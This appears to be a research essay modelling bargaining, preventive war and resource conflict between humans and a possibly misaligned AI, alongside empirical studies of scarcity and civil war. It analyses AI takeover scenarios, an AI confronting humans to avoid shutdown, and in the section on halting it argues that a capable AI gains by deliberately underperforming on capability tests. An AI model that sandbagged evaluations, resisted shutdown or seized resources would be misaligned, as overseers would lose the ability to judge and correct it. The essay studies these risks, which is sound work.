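Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing humans have. It would have little reason to steal but might still pollute the planet, and Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could pay such an AI with. If they did own something it wanted, it might also have a reason to take it.

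### Two sources of leverage

Peace could still leave people much worse off than they are now. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when a peaceful bargain would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal, called its disagreement point. If humans would lose most of their land and energy without a deal, they might accept one that left them much poorer than people were before AI.

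In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Let x be the share that would make people as well off as they were before AI. It can be small, because AI makes resources more productive. The model measures human welfare as

1 − e^(−mz),

where z is the human share and m is how productive resources have become in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and m was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If m rises to 10, a tenth of the resources gives them the same welfare, so x is 0.1.

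The model then asks how much an AI that cares nothing for humans would give up to get their cooperation. Let i be its independence, the fraction of its output it could still produce without them. At i = 0 it can do nothing alone, and at i = 1 it doesn't need anyone. Let h be the harm humans could do to it if bargaining failed, as a fraction of everything it could produce. With a deal that gives humans x, the AI keeps a fraction 1 − x of its full output. Without a deal it gets i − h. It will accept the deal only if 1 − x is larger than i − h, which means

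(1 − i) + h > x.

The left side is human leverage, made up of what the AI would lose without human help and what humans could cost it.

Suppose x is 0.1. An AI that would lose 20% of its output without people is better off leaving them a tenth of the resources than taking everything. If better robots cut that loss to 5%, it will no longer leave them that share unless they could also destroy more than another 5% of its output. If it doesn't need people at all, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output to keep their share.

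Greater intelligence doesn't by itself end the leverage people have when an AI needs them. If an AI became a thousand times more productive but would still lose a fifth of its output without people, they could still get just as large a share. But damage that would once have been serious may matter little to an AI that produces more. If people could destroy 10 units of output, they would destroy a fifth of the output of an AI that makes 50 units, but only a hundredth for one that makes 1,000.

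If resources become more productive, humans need a smaller share of them, which can offset this. Let k be what the AI could produce with all the resources, and x the share humans need. To deter an AI that doesn't need people from taking that share, humans must be able to threaten damage greater than kx, the output the AI would gain. If k rises from 50 to 1,000 while x falls from 0.1 to 0.005, kx stays at 5, and a threat to destroy 10 units is still enough. If x stays at 0.1, kx rises to 100, and the same threat is much too weak.

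Enough leverage makes a good deal for humans possible, but the AI may still get a deal that favors itself more. An AI that bargains very well will give humans only enough to keep them working, or whatever they could get without a deal if that is more. Mohseni tested about 16,000 combinations of assumptions. Being needed gave humans enough leverage for a good deal in 62% of the combinations, but an AI with no concern for humans agreed to one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

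Leverage may also belong to only a few people. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until they get no more than they would without a deal. A small group that controls the supply of computing does better. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. That group stays as well off as before AI until the AI can produce 92% of its output alone, even if the AI doesn't care about people at all. Everyone else stays as well off only if the AI cares a great deal about them by the time it can produce half of its output alone. Much of this gap comes from assuming that everyone else bargains less well and has more to lose. Still, human leverage over AI could protect only a few companies or governments.

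### How much an independent AI would have to care

If an AI needs nothing from humans and they can't hurt it, it gives them resources only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents how much it cares with a number, a, between 0 and 1. The AI gives weight a to human welfare and 1 − a to its own output, so at 0 it doesn't care about people at all, and at 1, which is perfect alignment, it cares only about them.

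Leaving humans the share x costs the AI kx units of output and adds 0.63 to human welfare. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if 0.63a is larger than (1 − a)kx. Rearranging gives

a > kx / (kx + 0.63).

With k = 100 and x = 0.1, the AI could make 10 units from the human share, and a has to be above 10/10.63, or 94%. With x = 0.01, the human share would yield 1 unit, and the bound falls to 1/1.63, or 61%. These are minimums. An AI with all the bargaining power would choose the share it liked best, and a would have to be above about 96% in the first case and 73% in the second for that share to reach x.

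The percentages depend on the units used for the AI's output and for human welfare, so no laboratory could test an AI and find it 94% aligned. The way the requirement changes as the economy develops is more informative.

This high requirement is compatible with Greenblatt's view that very slight concern might be enough to keep people alive, because Mohseni estimates what it would take to leave them as well off as before. Greenblatt also assumes an AI that would give up a fixed fraction of whatever it had, while Mohseni's AI values every additional unit of output as much as the last, so becoming richer doesn't make it more generous.

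### Where physical limits enter

The bound depends only on kx, so it can rise or fall as the economy grows:

| Change | k | x | Alignment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.1 | 94% |
| Human needs shrink tenfold | 100 | 0.01 | 61% |
| The AI's output then grows a hundredfold, but human needs stop shrinking | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99.4% |
| The AI's output grows a hundredfold and human needs shrink a hundredfold | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 61% |

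If human needs stop shrinking while the AI keeps finding more to do with the same resources, the level of alignment required approaches perfect alignment. If both stop changing, or if they keep pace, the required level stays the same.

A larger supply of energy doesn't change the requirement by itself. Doubling the supply halves the share that humans need but also doubles what the AI could make with the whole supply, so kx stays the same. With an independent AI of this kind, a low resource ceiling is therefore no more dangerous than a high one.

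The requirement depends on how much the AI can do with each joule and how few joules people can live well on. Physics leaves much more room to improve the AI's efficiency than to reduce people's needs. Landauer's limit would allow chips to become about a million times more efficient. The world uses only about 25 times as much energy as human bodies need to stay alive, so even if people could live as well as they do now on that minimum, their needs would fall only 25-fold. If the AI's output also rose in line with chip efficiency, kx would grow 40,000-fold, and a requirement of 61% would become 99.998%.

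That calculation is very rough, because people who lived as software might need far less energy, and reversible computers might do far more with each joule than Landauer's limit suggests. But it shows that the physical limit that works against humans in Mohseni's model is the body's fixed minimum need for energy. The AI's uses for that energy could keep improving long after people have stopped finding ways to live on less.

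The required alignment approaches perfection only if the AI's goal is insatiable and each unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it as its abilities grow. When Mohseni assumed this, about 42% of the tested combinations required alignment of between 90% and 99.99%. None of them did when the value of the AI's goal did not grow with its capability.

### Whether growth makes humans cheap to keep

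One objection to Mohseni's conclusion is that a huge economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its resources. Mohseni agrees that growth shrinks the share needed to satisfy people and can reduce how aligned an AI needs to be. But an independent AI with no concern for humans still loses output on every unit of resources it leaves them, however small their share. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Earth's sunlight.

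If resources become more productive for people as fast as they do for the AI, the requirement never approaches perfection. Mohseni therefore treats the objection as a challenge to the assumption that AI goals are insatiable. Mohseni accepts that this assumption may be false, but takes it seriously because people will always need some land, food and energy, while an open-ended goal can use any amount.

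This is a good reply to the claim that abundance alone would protect people, but it is less convincing as a prediction, because nobody knows whether AI systems will have goals of this kind. Mohseni also considers an AI that doesn't need humans and leaves them alone. If it could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, they would be as well off as before, even though they had no leverage and the AI didn't care about them. An insatiable AI would also want their resources, and it could take them without a war by outbidding people for land and energy.

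Competition between AI systems could make their concern for people harder to sustain. An AI that leaves resources to humans has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. If caring AIs leave people a tenth of what they have, uncaring ones will spread unless they expect to lose at least a tenth through penalties. Suppose monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 10% of what each one has. The expected loss is 5%, so the uncaring AIs take over. A 30% penalty would raise the expected loss to 15%, which is enough to stop them. Growth helps by reducing the share of resources that caring AIs give up to provide for people.

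### Stopping while humans still can

People could also use their leverage to stop an AI while it still needs them. In Mohseni's model, people and an AI first agree on a division while people can still halt the AI's development. If people let development continue, the AI becomes more capable and less dependent on them, and the two sides bargain again. People halt development when they expect the new deal to be worse for them than the current one.

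Like preventive war, halting can be wasteful because people give up gains that the other side, here the AI, can't reliably promise to share. If the AI could bind itself in advance to leave people a particular share, they would halt only when no later division could make both sides better off than halting would. Such a commitment is easiest to get while people can still halt, because afterward the AI has less reason to offer one.

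Moderate alignment can make wasteful halts more common. In one example, Mohseni varied how independent the later AI would be and how much bargaining power it would have. People halted wastefully in 65% of cases when the AI didn't care about them, and in 86% when it was 80% aligned. The moderately aligned AI gave people all the resources in the first deal, so they had more to lose by letting it continue. Wasteful halts fell to 43% of cases at 99% alignment and disappeared at 99.8%.

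A physical limit could make halting unnecessary if it kept the AI dependent on humans. A limit on energy probably wouldn't do that, since an AI could replace human workers without using more energy than the economy already does. Better robots could therefore end human leverage even if the economy had stopped growing.

People also have to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to do badly on tests deliberately, even if it is well aligned and expects to do good by continuing. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it, and testers have a 30% chance of noticing that it is holding back. Hiding its abilities then has an expected benefit of 70, so it gains by hiding them if the drawbacks come to less than that. In Mohseni's model, aligned and misaligned systems hide their abilities alike, so catching a system doing this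 doesn't show whether it is aligned.

Mohseni suggests tracking how much of the labor, chips and power that AI systems need still depends on people, and recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. An AI might deliberately fail a capability test, but it would have more trouble hiding who runs the mines, power plants and chip factories.

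## Whether slower growth raises or lowers the stakes

People who can halt an AI can also slow it down, and they could slow the economy around it. Slowing the AI and slowing the economy are easy to confuse, but one can raise the risk of conflict while the other lowers it.

An economy might slow because it reaches a physical limit, such as the amount of waste heat Earth can shed without becoming too hot to live on. AI could keep getting more capable after this involuntary slowdown, because computers can become more energy-efficient. A society could also choose to stop growing long before it reaches a physical limit. Post-growth economists recommend something like this for rich countries, which they think should pursue well-being instead of higher output.

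Pacing AI development means slowing the improvement of AI systems, whatever the rest of the economy does. Its best-known advocate, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the same essay, he looks forward to AI greatly accelerating economic growth. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a rule would delay a shift in power between people and AI, but farms, factories and power plants could keep growing as before.

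A physical limit to growth would be a poor substitute for such rules. A reader commenting on *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* once hoped that data centers would run short of cheap energy, but now thinks AI is moving too fast and that its owners will get the remaining energy first. The reader is probably right about the timing, since the heat limit would be decades away even if energy use grew by 30% a year.

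### When growth makes people worth keeping

In Thompson's model, an AI with complete control taxes people instead of taking everything if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here T is the yearly tax, S is what taking everything yields in the first year, s is what it yields in each later year, and d is the AI's patience.

Thompson keeps these amounts constant over time. The following extension, which is not in Thompson's paper, lets them grow. If human output rises at a rate g, next year's tax is 1 + g times as large, and so is whatever the AI could still take after a seizure. The AI therefore acts as if its patience were d(1 + g), and the condition becomes

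d(1 + g)(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If d(1 + g) reaches 1, the sums behind this formula become infinite, but the AI still prefers taxes because they yield more in every later year.

Suppose an AI has d = 0.65, with S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. Without growth, taxing people forever is worth 11.4 to the AI and taking everything is worth 11.9, so it takes everything. At 5% growth, taxing is worth 12.6 and taking everything is worth 12.1, so it taxes. The end of growth would be disastrous for people under this AI, because it would switch from taxing them to taking everything.

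For most AIs, though, 5% growth would not change the choice. With these numbers, an AI with d above 0.67 taxes people even without growth, and one with d below 0.63 takes everything even at 5%. Explosive growth of 30% would matter to many more AIs, since any with d of at least 0.52 would then tax people. But it would not restrain an extremely short-sighted AI. With d = 0.3, the economy would have to grow by more than 120% a year before taxing people was worthwhile. Some researchers want to build AI systems that care only about the near future, because these might be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson warns that this could backfire if such a system became powerful anyway.

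The AI might also know in advance when growth will end. If 5% growth stops in a particular year, the AI with d = 0.65 taxes people until that year and then takes everything. A year before growth stops, it would get 12.09 by taxing once more and then taking everything, but only 11.95 by taking everything immediately. People who expected this would have little reason to build anything lasting, so the economy might stop growing sooner.

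Thompson suggests that an AI could avoid this kind of problem by binding itself to a limit on taxes, because people who trusted the limit would invest and produce more. That works only while investment can still raise output, so the AI would have less to gain from the promise once output reached a ceiling.

All this assumes that resources grow equally fast whoever controls them. If they grew faster under the AI's control, growth could make taking them more attractive. Suppose that human output grows by 5% a year, but what the AI can get from seized resources grows by 15%. Taking everything is then worth 13.0, more than the 12.6 from taxes. In this example, the AI's choice changes once the growth rate of what it can get from seized resources exceeds about 11%. An AI that was much better than people at running farms and factories might well exceed that rate.

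### When growth is worth fighting over

Growth can also give people a reason to attack an AI before it gets stronger, as a two-year version of Fearon's model of preventive war shows. The two sides divide a total of 1 this year and 1 + g next year. People, the weakening side, have a chance q₁ of winning a war now and a lower chance q₂ next year. Winning now would give them both years' totals. War reduces their payoff by c now and by nothing later, and they value both years equally.

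Fighting now is worth q₁(2 + g) − c. Waiting is worth at most 1 + q₂(1 + g), which is everything this year plus what it could win by fighting next year. It therefore fights now if

(q₁ − q₂)(1 + g) > 1 − q₁ + c.

Slower growth can make conflict less likely by reducing what humans lose if they wait while an AI gains power. Suppose humans have a 60% chance of beating an AI this year and a 20% chance next year. The winner would take all output in both years, but fighting now would destroy human resources equal to 10% of this year's output. To keep the peace, the AI can offer humans at most all of this year's output, plus the 20% of next year's that their weaker position would get them. If output doesn't grow, humans expect 1.1 years' worth of output from fighting and up to 1.2 from peace, so the AI can offer them enough to prevent a war. Growth makes next year's output a larger part of the total,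 and humans expect 60% of it if they fight now but only 20% if they wait. In this example, they attack if growth is above 25%.

| Growth | Fighting now | Best possible peace | Fighting now, if war stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.10 |

Growth encourages war here because it puts more of the total in the later period, when humans will be weak. The 25% growth rate need not be annual. If each period lasted a decade, ordinary growth of about 2.3% a year would be enough. Assuming that a later war would do no harm also makes waiting look better than it might be, because humans who feared fighting later could demand less then.

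The last column shows what happens if the war ends growth, for example by destroying power grids and chip factories. Fighting is then worth 1.1 no matter how fast the economy would have grown, while the value of peace rises with growth. Faster growth therefore leads to preventive war only if the winner can expect to enjoy most of that growth.

Economists who study conflict have found similar effects in other models. In the model in Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, conflict wastes more when the two sides care more about the future and when resources could grow faster. This contradicts the usual expectation that rivals cooperate more when the future matters to them, as in Salib and Goldstein's argument that future trade could keep the peace between humans and AI. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete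 Information*, explain why even rivals who understand each other perfectly might fight. If doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow, a victory can bring a permanent advantage whose benefits compound.

For example, two equally strong rivals might each own half of an economy that produces 1 unit a year, and each spend 0.1 a year guarding against the other. Peace leaves each with 0.4 a year. War would cost each 0.3 in total, but the winner would own everything and have nobody left to guard against, so each could expect 0.5 a year on average. War is worthwhile if the extra 0.1 a year is worth more than the 0.3 it costs. For a rival with d = 0.65, the extra is worth 0.29 without growth and 0.31 at 5% growth, so war is worthwhile only in the second case.

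The same patience and growth rate that made an AI tax people instead of taking everything in Thompson's model would make it go to war here. Growth makes future income matter more in both cases, but taking everything ruins that income in Thompson's model, whereas victory secures it here.

The fear of being shut down could work the same way. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a misaligned AI that can confront humans to remove the risk of being shut down. Confrontation benefits the AI only if its patience is above a critical level, because a patient AI has more to lose from being shut down. Patience therefore endangers people in this model, whereas Thompson expects it to protect them.

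The rivals' wealth may matter separately from how fast it is growing. McBride and Skaperdas find that war is more likely when incomes are low, when the rivals care more about the future, and when fighting is less destructive. If so, an economy that stopped growing after everyone had become rich would be safer than one that stopped while people were poor. But Skaperdas and Syropoulos find that larger initial resources make conflict more wasteful. The two results may be compatible, since people can fight over resources but give up income from work to do so.

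### Slowing the shift in power

Slowing AI progress could reduce the danger of preventive war without reducing growth, because humans would lose their ability to win more gradually. In the two-year example, if slower progress left humans with a 30% chance of winning next year instead of 20%, they would attack only if growth exceeded 67%.

Pacing can help prevent war even if it only delays the same loss of power. Suppose there are three years, no growth and a total of 1 to divide each year. Humans start with a 60% chance of winning, and fighting immediately is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7 to them. If their chance drops to 20% in the second year and stays there, the best possible peace is worth only 1.4, so they attack. If it drops to 40% in the second year and 20% in the third, peace can be worth as much as 1.8, which is more than fighting. Humans end up just as weak, but in the second year they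 are still strong enough to insist on a larger share of what is left.

Economic growth of more than about 16% a year would undo this benefit, because humans would attack even with the slower decline. Pacing alone also doesn't protect people once they have become weak, so its value depends partly on what they do with the extra time. Amodei wants developers to use that time to make AI safer. People could also use it to negotiate binding commitments from AI systems while they still have something to bargain with.

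Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, doubts that one country can gain enough time on its own. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. A long pause could also be wasteful, since in Mohseni's model people sometimes halt an AI even though both sides could have gained by continuing.

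A more basic objection is that slower progress might not be safer. Thompson cites a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster technological development never increases existential risk overall and may reduce it, because safety also arrives sooner. This is a good argument against slowing all technology equally, but a weaker one against Amodei's proposal, which would slow AI capabilities while safety research continued.

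The prospect of rapid growth may also tempt people to build AI before it is safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk of immediate extinction a planner should accept for the growth that AI would bring if all went well. The acceptable risk rises with the growth rate. Patient planners accept more risk than impatient ones because most of the benefits come later.

These results depend heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption improves people's lives somewhat less than the one before, the planner accepts almost no risk, because even unlimited consumption would add only a finite amount to people's welfare. So anyone who thinks very rapid growth justifies a serious risk of extinction must believe people will keep benefiting from more consumption long after they are extremely rich.

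### When scarcity makes a resource worth more

As a resource runs low, its price can rise so much that the remaining stock is worth more than the larger stock was before. Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2011), in *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, base a model of war on this effect. One country owns a finite stock of a resource, such as oil, and sells it to another, which can also build an army and invade. War destroys part of the remaining stock, and a bigger army lets the buyer capture more of the stock.

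What happens depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Demand is inelastic if this number is below 1 and elastic if it is above 1. The table shows how much buyers pay in total as the quantity sold falls.

| Quantity sold | Total paid, inelastic demand (0.5) | Total paid, elastic demand (2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 |
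| 0.1 | 10 | 0.32 |

In the simplest version of the theory, an army of a certain size can capture the whole stock of a resource. A buyer that invades gains what it would otherwise have paid for the resource, minus the cost of the army. If demand is inelastic, those payments grow without limit as the resource runs out, so war eventually becomes worthwhile however expensive the army is.

With elastic demand, the payments shrink toward zero as the resource runs out, and a buyer that prefers peace today will continue to prefer it. Depletion therefore makes war less likely. The risk is highest at the start, when a large enough stock can tempt the buyer to invade.

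Competition among sellers can make war start sooner. Firms that expect an invasion try to sell their stock first, since they would lose whatever was left. This makes the resource scarcer and, if demand is inelastic, makes an invasion more attractive. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If the buyer can capture enough of the stock and nothing limits how fast firms can extract it, war breaks out immediately. This happens even if the war would be infinitely harmful to the sellers' country, because no single firm can prevent it.

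A government that controlled sales could avoid some of these wars by selling more slowly. But it could not promise to keep offering good terms, so the buyer would maintain an army to get them. The government would in effect pay for that army by accepting less for the resource. If it would lose more this way than in a war, it would let war happen, even in some cases where competing firms would have avoided it. Rivalry among buyers also leads to more arming. In one version of the model, each of four buyers arms 50% more heavily than each of two would, given the same amount of resource per buyer.

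Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the War of the Pacific, which Chile fought against Bolivia and Peru from 1879 to 1884 over deposits of guano and nitrates. The border had long been disputed, but hostilities began only after the minerals became valuable. British farmers were reluctant to switch to other fertilizers when prices rose, which suggests that demand was inelastic. But the deposits became valuable mainly because people had found a major new use for them, not because they were running out. The war is therefore better evidence that a resource's rising value encourages conflict than that depletion does. Their other example, ancient wars over the cedars of Lebanon, fits depletion better, but the evidence about what caused those wars is much thinner.

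The theory could apply to AI systems that buy energy from people. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates that the elasticity of demand for oil is between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run. If AI systems were as reluctant to cut their energy use, they could gain more by seizing energy during a shortage. AI systems that could easily delay their work or use more efficient chips would have less reason to fight.

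Using sunlight today, unlike burning oil, leaves just as much for tomorrow. But a fixed supply of solar power still becomes scarcer relative to demand if the number of AI systems keeps growing or they keep finding new uses for it. A physical limit on energy could therefore raise its value as long as the rest of the economy kept growing. If people also chose to limit demand, the price would not have to rise, and this reason for war would not get stronger.

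### The case for building AI in a post-growth economy

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that advanced AI would be much more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth than in one that aims for everyone to have enough. They worry that an AI trained to pursue growth could come to see people as resources for its own expansion. They also point to an arms race between companies competing for profit, data and market dominance.

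Their alternative is satisficing, or meeting several separate requirements without pushing any single goal to an extreme. An AI might have to ensure that everyone has enough food, health care and energy while keeping pollution and land use below set limits. It could not make up for hunger by producing more electricity. O'Neill and colleagues take their limits from the economist Kate Raworth's "doughnut", whose inner edge represents what people need and whose outer edge represents what the planet can bear.

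They would enforce some of these limits by capping data centers' energy use or setting budgets for computing. Greater efficiency alone would not be enough, because people tend to use the savings to produce and consume more. They also favor nonprofit or cooperative ownership of AI companies, and they prefer tools that people control to agents that make their own decisions.

The concern about companies is more convincing than the one about goals. Developers train AI systems on tasks such as writing code and answering questions, not on maximizing national output, so a post-growth economy that used the same training methods could produce AI systems with the same unintended goals. Asking an AI for only a sufficient amount would not guarantee that it wanted no more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a single insatiable goal among many is enough to make an AI always want more.

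An energy cap would limit growth and could also slow AI considerably, but it would not stop it. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubles about every 23 months. At that rate, data centers with a fixed energy supply could do 39 times as much computing after ten years. Between 2010 and 2024, however, the computing used to train leading models doubled about every five months, a rate that would multiply it by several million in a decade. Better software could offset some of the slowdown. A computing budget would restrict AI more directly, because more efficient chips would not get around it.

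If these precautions failed and an AI took control anyway, a lack of growth could make things worse. The AI with d = 0.65 taxes people at 5% growth but takes everything at zero growth. Successful satisficing would solve this problem. Suppose the AI wants only 4 units a year, the amount it can collect in taxes. If it took everything, it would have 10 units in the first year and only 1 in each later year. Even if it stored what it didn't need, it would run short from the fourth year onward, so it would be better off taxing people whether or not the economy was growing.

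An AI that is only a tool could not tax or dispossess anyone. The post-growth proposal would therefore be safe mostly because it limits AI's goals and capabilities. A growing economy could adopt those limits too, though companies might accept them more readily under less pressure to expand.

### When other economies keep growing

A country that stopped growing could fall behind those that didn't. If two economies start out equal and one stops growing while the other grows by 5% a year, the second is 63% larger after ten years. If AI lets the second grow by 30% a year instead, it is almost 14 times as large as the first.

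If each country's chance of winning a war matched its share of their combined output, the country that stopped growing would see its chance fall from 50% to 38% in the first case and to 7% in the second. It would then have the same motive for preventive war as humans facing an AI that was getting stronger. Slower growth in just one country could therefore create a motive for war that slower growth everywhere might reduce. Economic size is only a rough guide to military strength, and a country with nuclear weapons might remain safe despite falling far behind. But if the growing country also developed much more capable AI, the smaller one might not be able to rely on its nuclear weapons.

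O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons, and suggest developing it in an international institution modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. This would deal with the problem if every major power joined. They do not explain what a country with strict caps should do if its rivals refuse to adopt them.

Under Lifland's fallback plan for AI, if negotiations failed and China were determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. A post-growth country could treat its caps the same way, keeping them only as long as it could still deter countries without caps.

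## What scarcity and slow growth have done to human conflict

In the models, whether slower growth prevents or causes conflict depends on numbers that nobody has measured for AI, though researchers have tried to measure some of them for people. We can't learn much about whether poverty causes war by comparing rich countries with poor ones, because war makes countries poor and bad government can cause both poverty and war. The better studies use events outside the fighters' control, such as changes in weather or world prices, that affect incomes more in some places than in others.

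### Rainfall and civil war in Africa

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used rainfall to study how economic growth affected civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. In the median country south of the Sahara, farmers irrigate only 1% of cropland, so a dry year shrinks the economy. War can also slow growth, but it doesn't cause droughts, so the study first estimates how rainfall affected growth, then tests whether the part of growth explained by rainfall predicted civil conflict, meaning fighting that involved a government and killed at least 25 people in a year.

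By that measure, 27% of the country-years had a conflict. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of conflict in the following year rose by more than 12 points, which would take an average country from 27% to about 40%. The effect was about as large in the richer and more democratic African countries as in the others. But the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 23 points. Rainfall was also a fairly weak predictor of growth, which makes the method less reliable.

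The study measured changes in rainfall from one year to the next, so a return to normal after a wet year counted as a fall, just as a drought did. If a place gets 1,000 millimeters of rain, then 1,300, then 1,000 again, rainfall has dropped by 23% without any drought. Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found that the result came from cases like this. Conflict was more common two years after heavy rain, but not significantly more common after low rain. In data extended to 2009, Ciccone found no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

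Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the effect of growth survives if they use the amount of rain instead of the change in rain. In that version, a five-point fall in growth raises the chance of conflict by 9 or 10 points, though the result is borderline significant. They also found that rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999, so the later years can't show whether falling incomes cause war, which is a fair answer to the second criticism. But they report that newer versions of the conflict and rainfall records match the old ones surprisingly poorly, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89. Slower growth may well make conflict more likely, as the original study found, but the 12-point figure deserves little confidence.

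*Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (Christian and Barrett, 2024) explains that such studies can also go wrong because two unrelated things that rise and fall slowly over the same few decades can look related. Christian and Barrett's earlier slides, *The Perils of Panel IV Estimation* (2021), discuss two well-known studies of conflict, one of which used interest rates to isolate changes in growth and found that a 4% negative shock raised the risk of conflict by 30%. Slow trends probably don't explain the African result, because rainfall changes too quickly, but there are now good reasons to prefer evidence from within countries.

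### Coffee, oil and two opposed forces

Some of the best evidence of that kind comes from Colombia. The economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) followed more than 950 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, during a civil war between guerrillas, paramilitaries and the government. They compared municipalities that produced a lot of coffee or oil with the others as world prices changed.

Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. In the average coffee-growing municipality, this led to 18% more guerrilla attacks, 31% more paramilitary attacks and 14% more war deaths, relative to places that grew no coffee. Violence also increased when oil gained value. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks in oil-producing municipalities rose by an extra 14%.

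Dube and Vargas explain this with two opposing effects. Growing coffee takes a lot of labor, so the slump cut wages and working hours. This lowered the opportunity cost of fighting, because people gave up less by joining an armed group. Pumping oil employs few people but brings in a lot of money, so the boom raised what armed groups could win without giving many potential recruits a better job. Local governments in the oil regions collected more revenue, and kidnappings of politicians and other leaders increased. Satellite images show that coca planting did not grow faster in coffee areas, which is evidence against the rival explanation that ruined coffee farmers switched to coca and the drug war followed. The same pattern appeared in other exports. Higher prices for coal and gold increased violence, while higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco reduced it.

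Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, checked whether this holds more widely. They found 46 studies that credibly isolated the effect of world prices, and could put 88 estimates from 37 of them on a common scale. The table gives the change in conflict, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in price. The first average assumes nothing about studies outside the sample. The second allows the true effect to vary from place to place and gives imprecise studies more weight than the first does.

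| Commodity | Estimates | First average | Second average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm products | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals from small-scale mining | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mining | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |

These small estimates can imply large effects, because commodity prices can change a lot. The first farm estimate implies that a 190% rise in coffee prices in the 1990s cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. The oil result is the most certain in the table. The second farm estimate could easily be due to chance, and four estimates are too few to conclude much about commercial mining.

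Across all commodities together, Blair and colleagues found no effect, as you would expect if the two forces roughly cancel. That would also help explain why the economists Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman found that price shocks don't start new conflicts, even in high-risk countries. Bazzi and Blattman also used data for whole countries, and fighting often stays in one region.

An AI would not join a militia because its wages had fallen. An attack could still have an opportunity cost, since a computer planning one isn't earning money. But if owners keep copying AI workers until each earns only enough to cover its upkeep, diverting a copy to an attack gives up almost no profit, whether or not the economy is growing. The Colombian findings on coffee are therefore weak evidence about what AI systems would do.

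This evidence is more informative about people. In the earlier example of 25 people and a fixed resource, copying AI workers cut the wage from 20 to 1 and raised the price of the resource from 5 to 100. This is like a coffee slump and an oil boom hitting the same part of Colombia. People who lived by their work would have less to lose by fighting and more to gain, so both changes would push them toward violence. But they might not be able to fight for long. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argue that poverty leads to civil war mainly because poor governments have weak armies and bad roads, and a government or company with advanced AI would presumably have neither.

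### A bad year and a permanent limit

Droughts and price slumps usually pass, but a limit to growth would not. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel have shown that this difference affects whether people fight. Suppose a farmer who fights gives up this year's income of 10 for a chance of winning land, and that this chance is worth 8. The farmer stays at home. If a drought cuts this year's income to 5, fighting becomes worthwhile, because the land will recover when the rain returns and the chance of winning it is still worth 8. But if the land becomes half as productive forever, income falls to 5 and the value of the chance falls to 4, so the farmer stays at home.

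The end of growth differs from both cases because it need not reduce anyone's present income. If this year's income stays at 10 and the land will never yield more, winning the land is worth less than it would be in a growing economy. A gentle and permanent end to growth could therefore make fighting less attractive, but an abrupt one that put people out of work would at first resemble a drought. This reasoning doesn't apply to a resource that becomes more valuable because it is scarce, as in the theory of resource wars.

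So studies of sudden shocks are better evidence about the transition to a long period of stagnation than about the stagnation itself, whose effects they can't measure directly.

### Mines and what their captors do next

Berman, Couttenier and colleagues (2017), in *This Mine is Mine! How Minerals Fuel Conflicts in Africa*, divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometers across and recorded which of 14 minerals each one produced between 1997 and 2010. They then tracked how violence within each square changed with the world price of its main mineral. A price rise of one standard deviation increased the yearly chance of violence in a mining area from 16.9% to 22.5%. They estimate that the long boom in mineral prices over this period accounts for 14% to 24% of the average violence across African countries. Their measure of violence includes riots and protests as well as battles.

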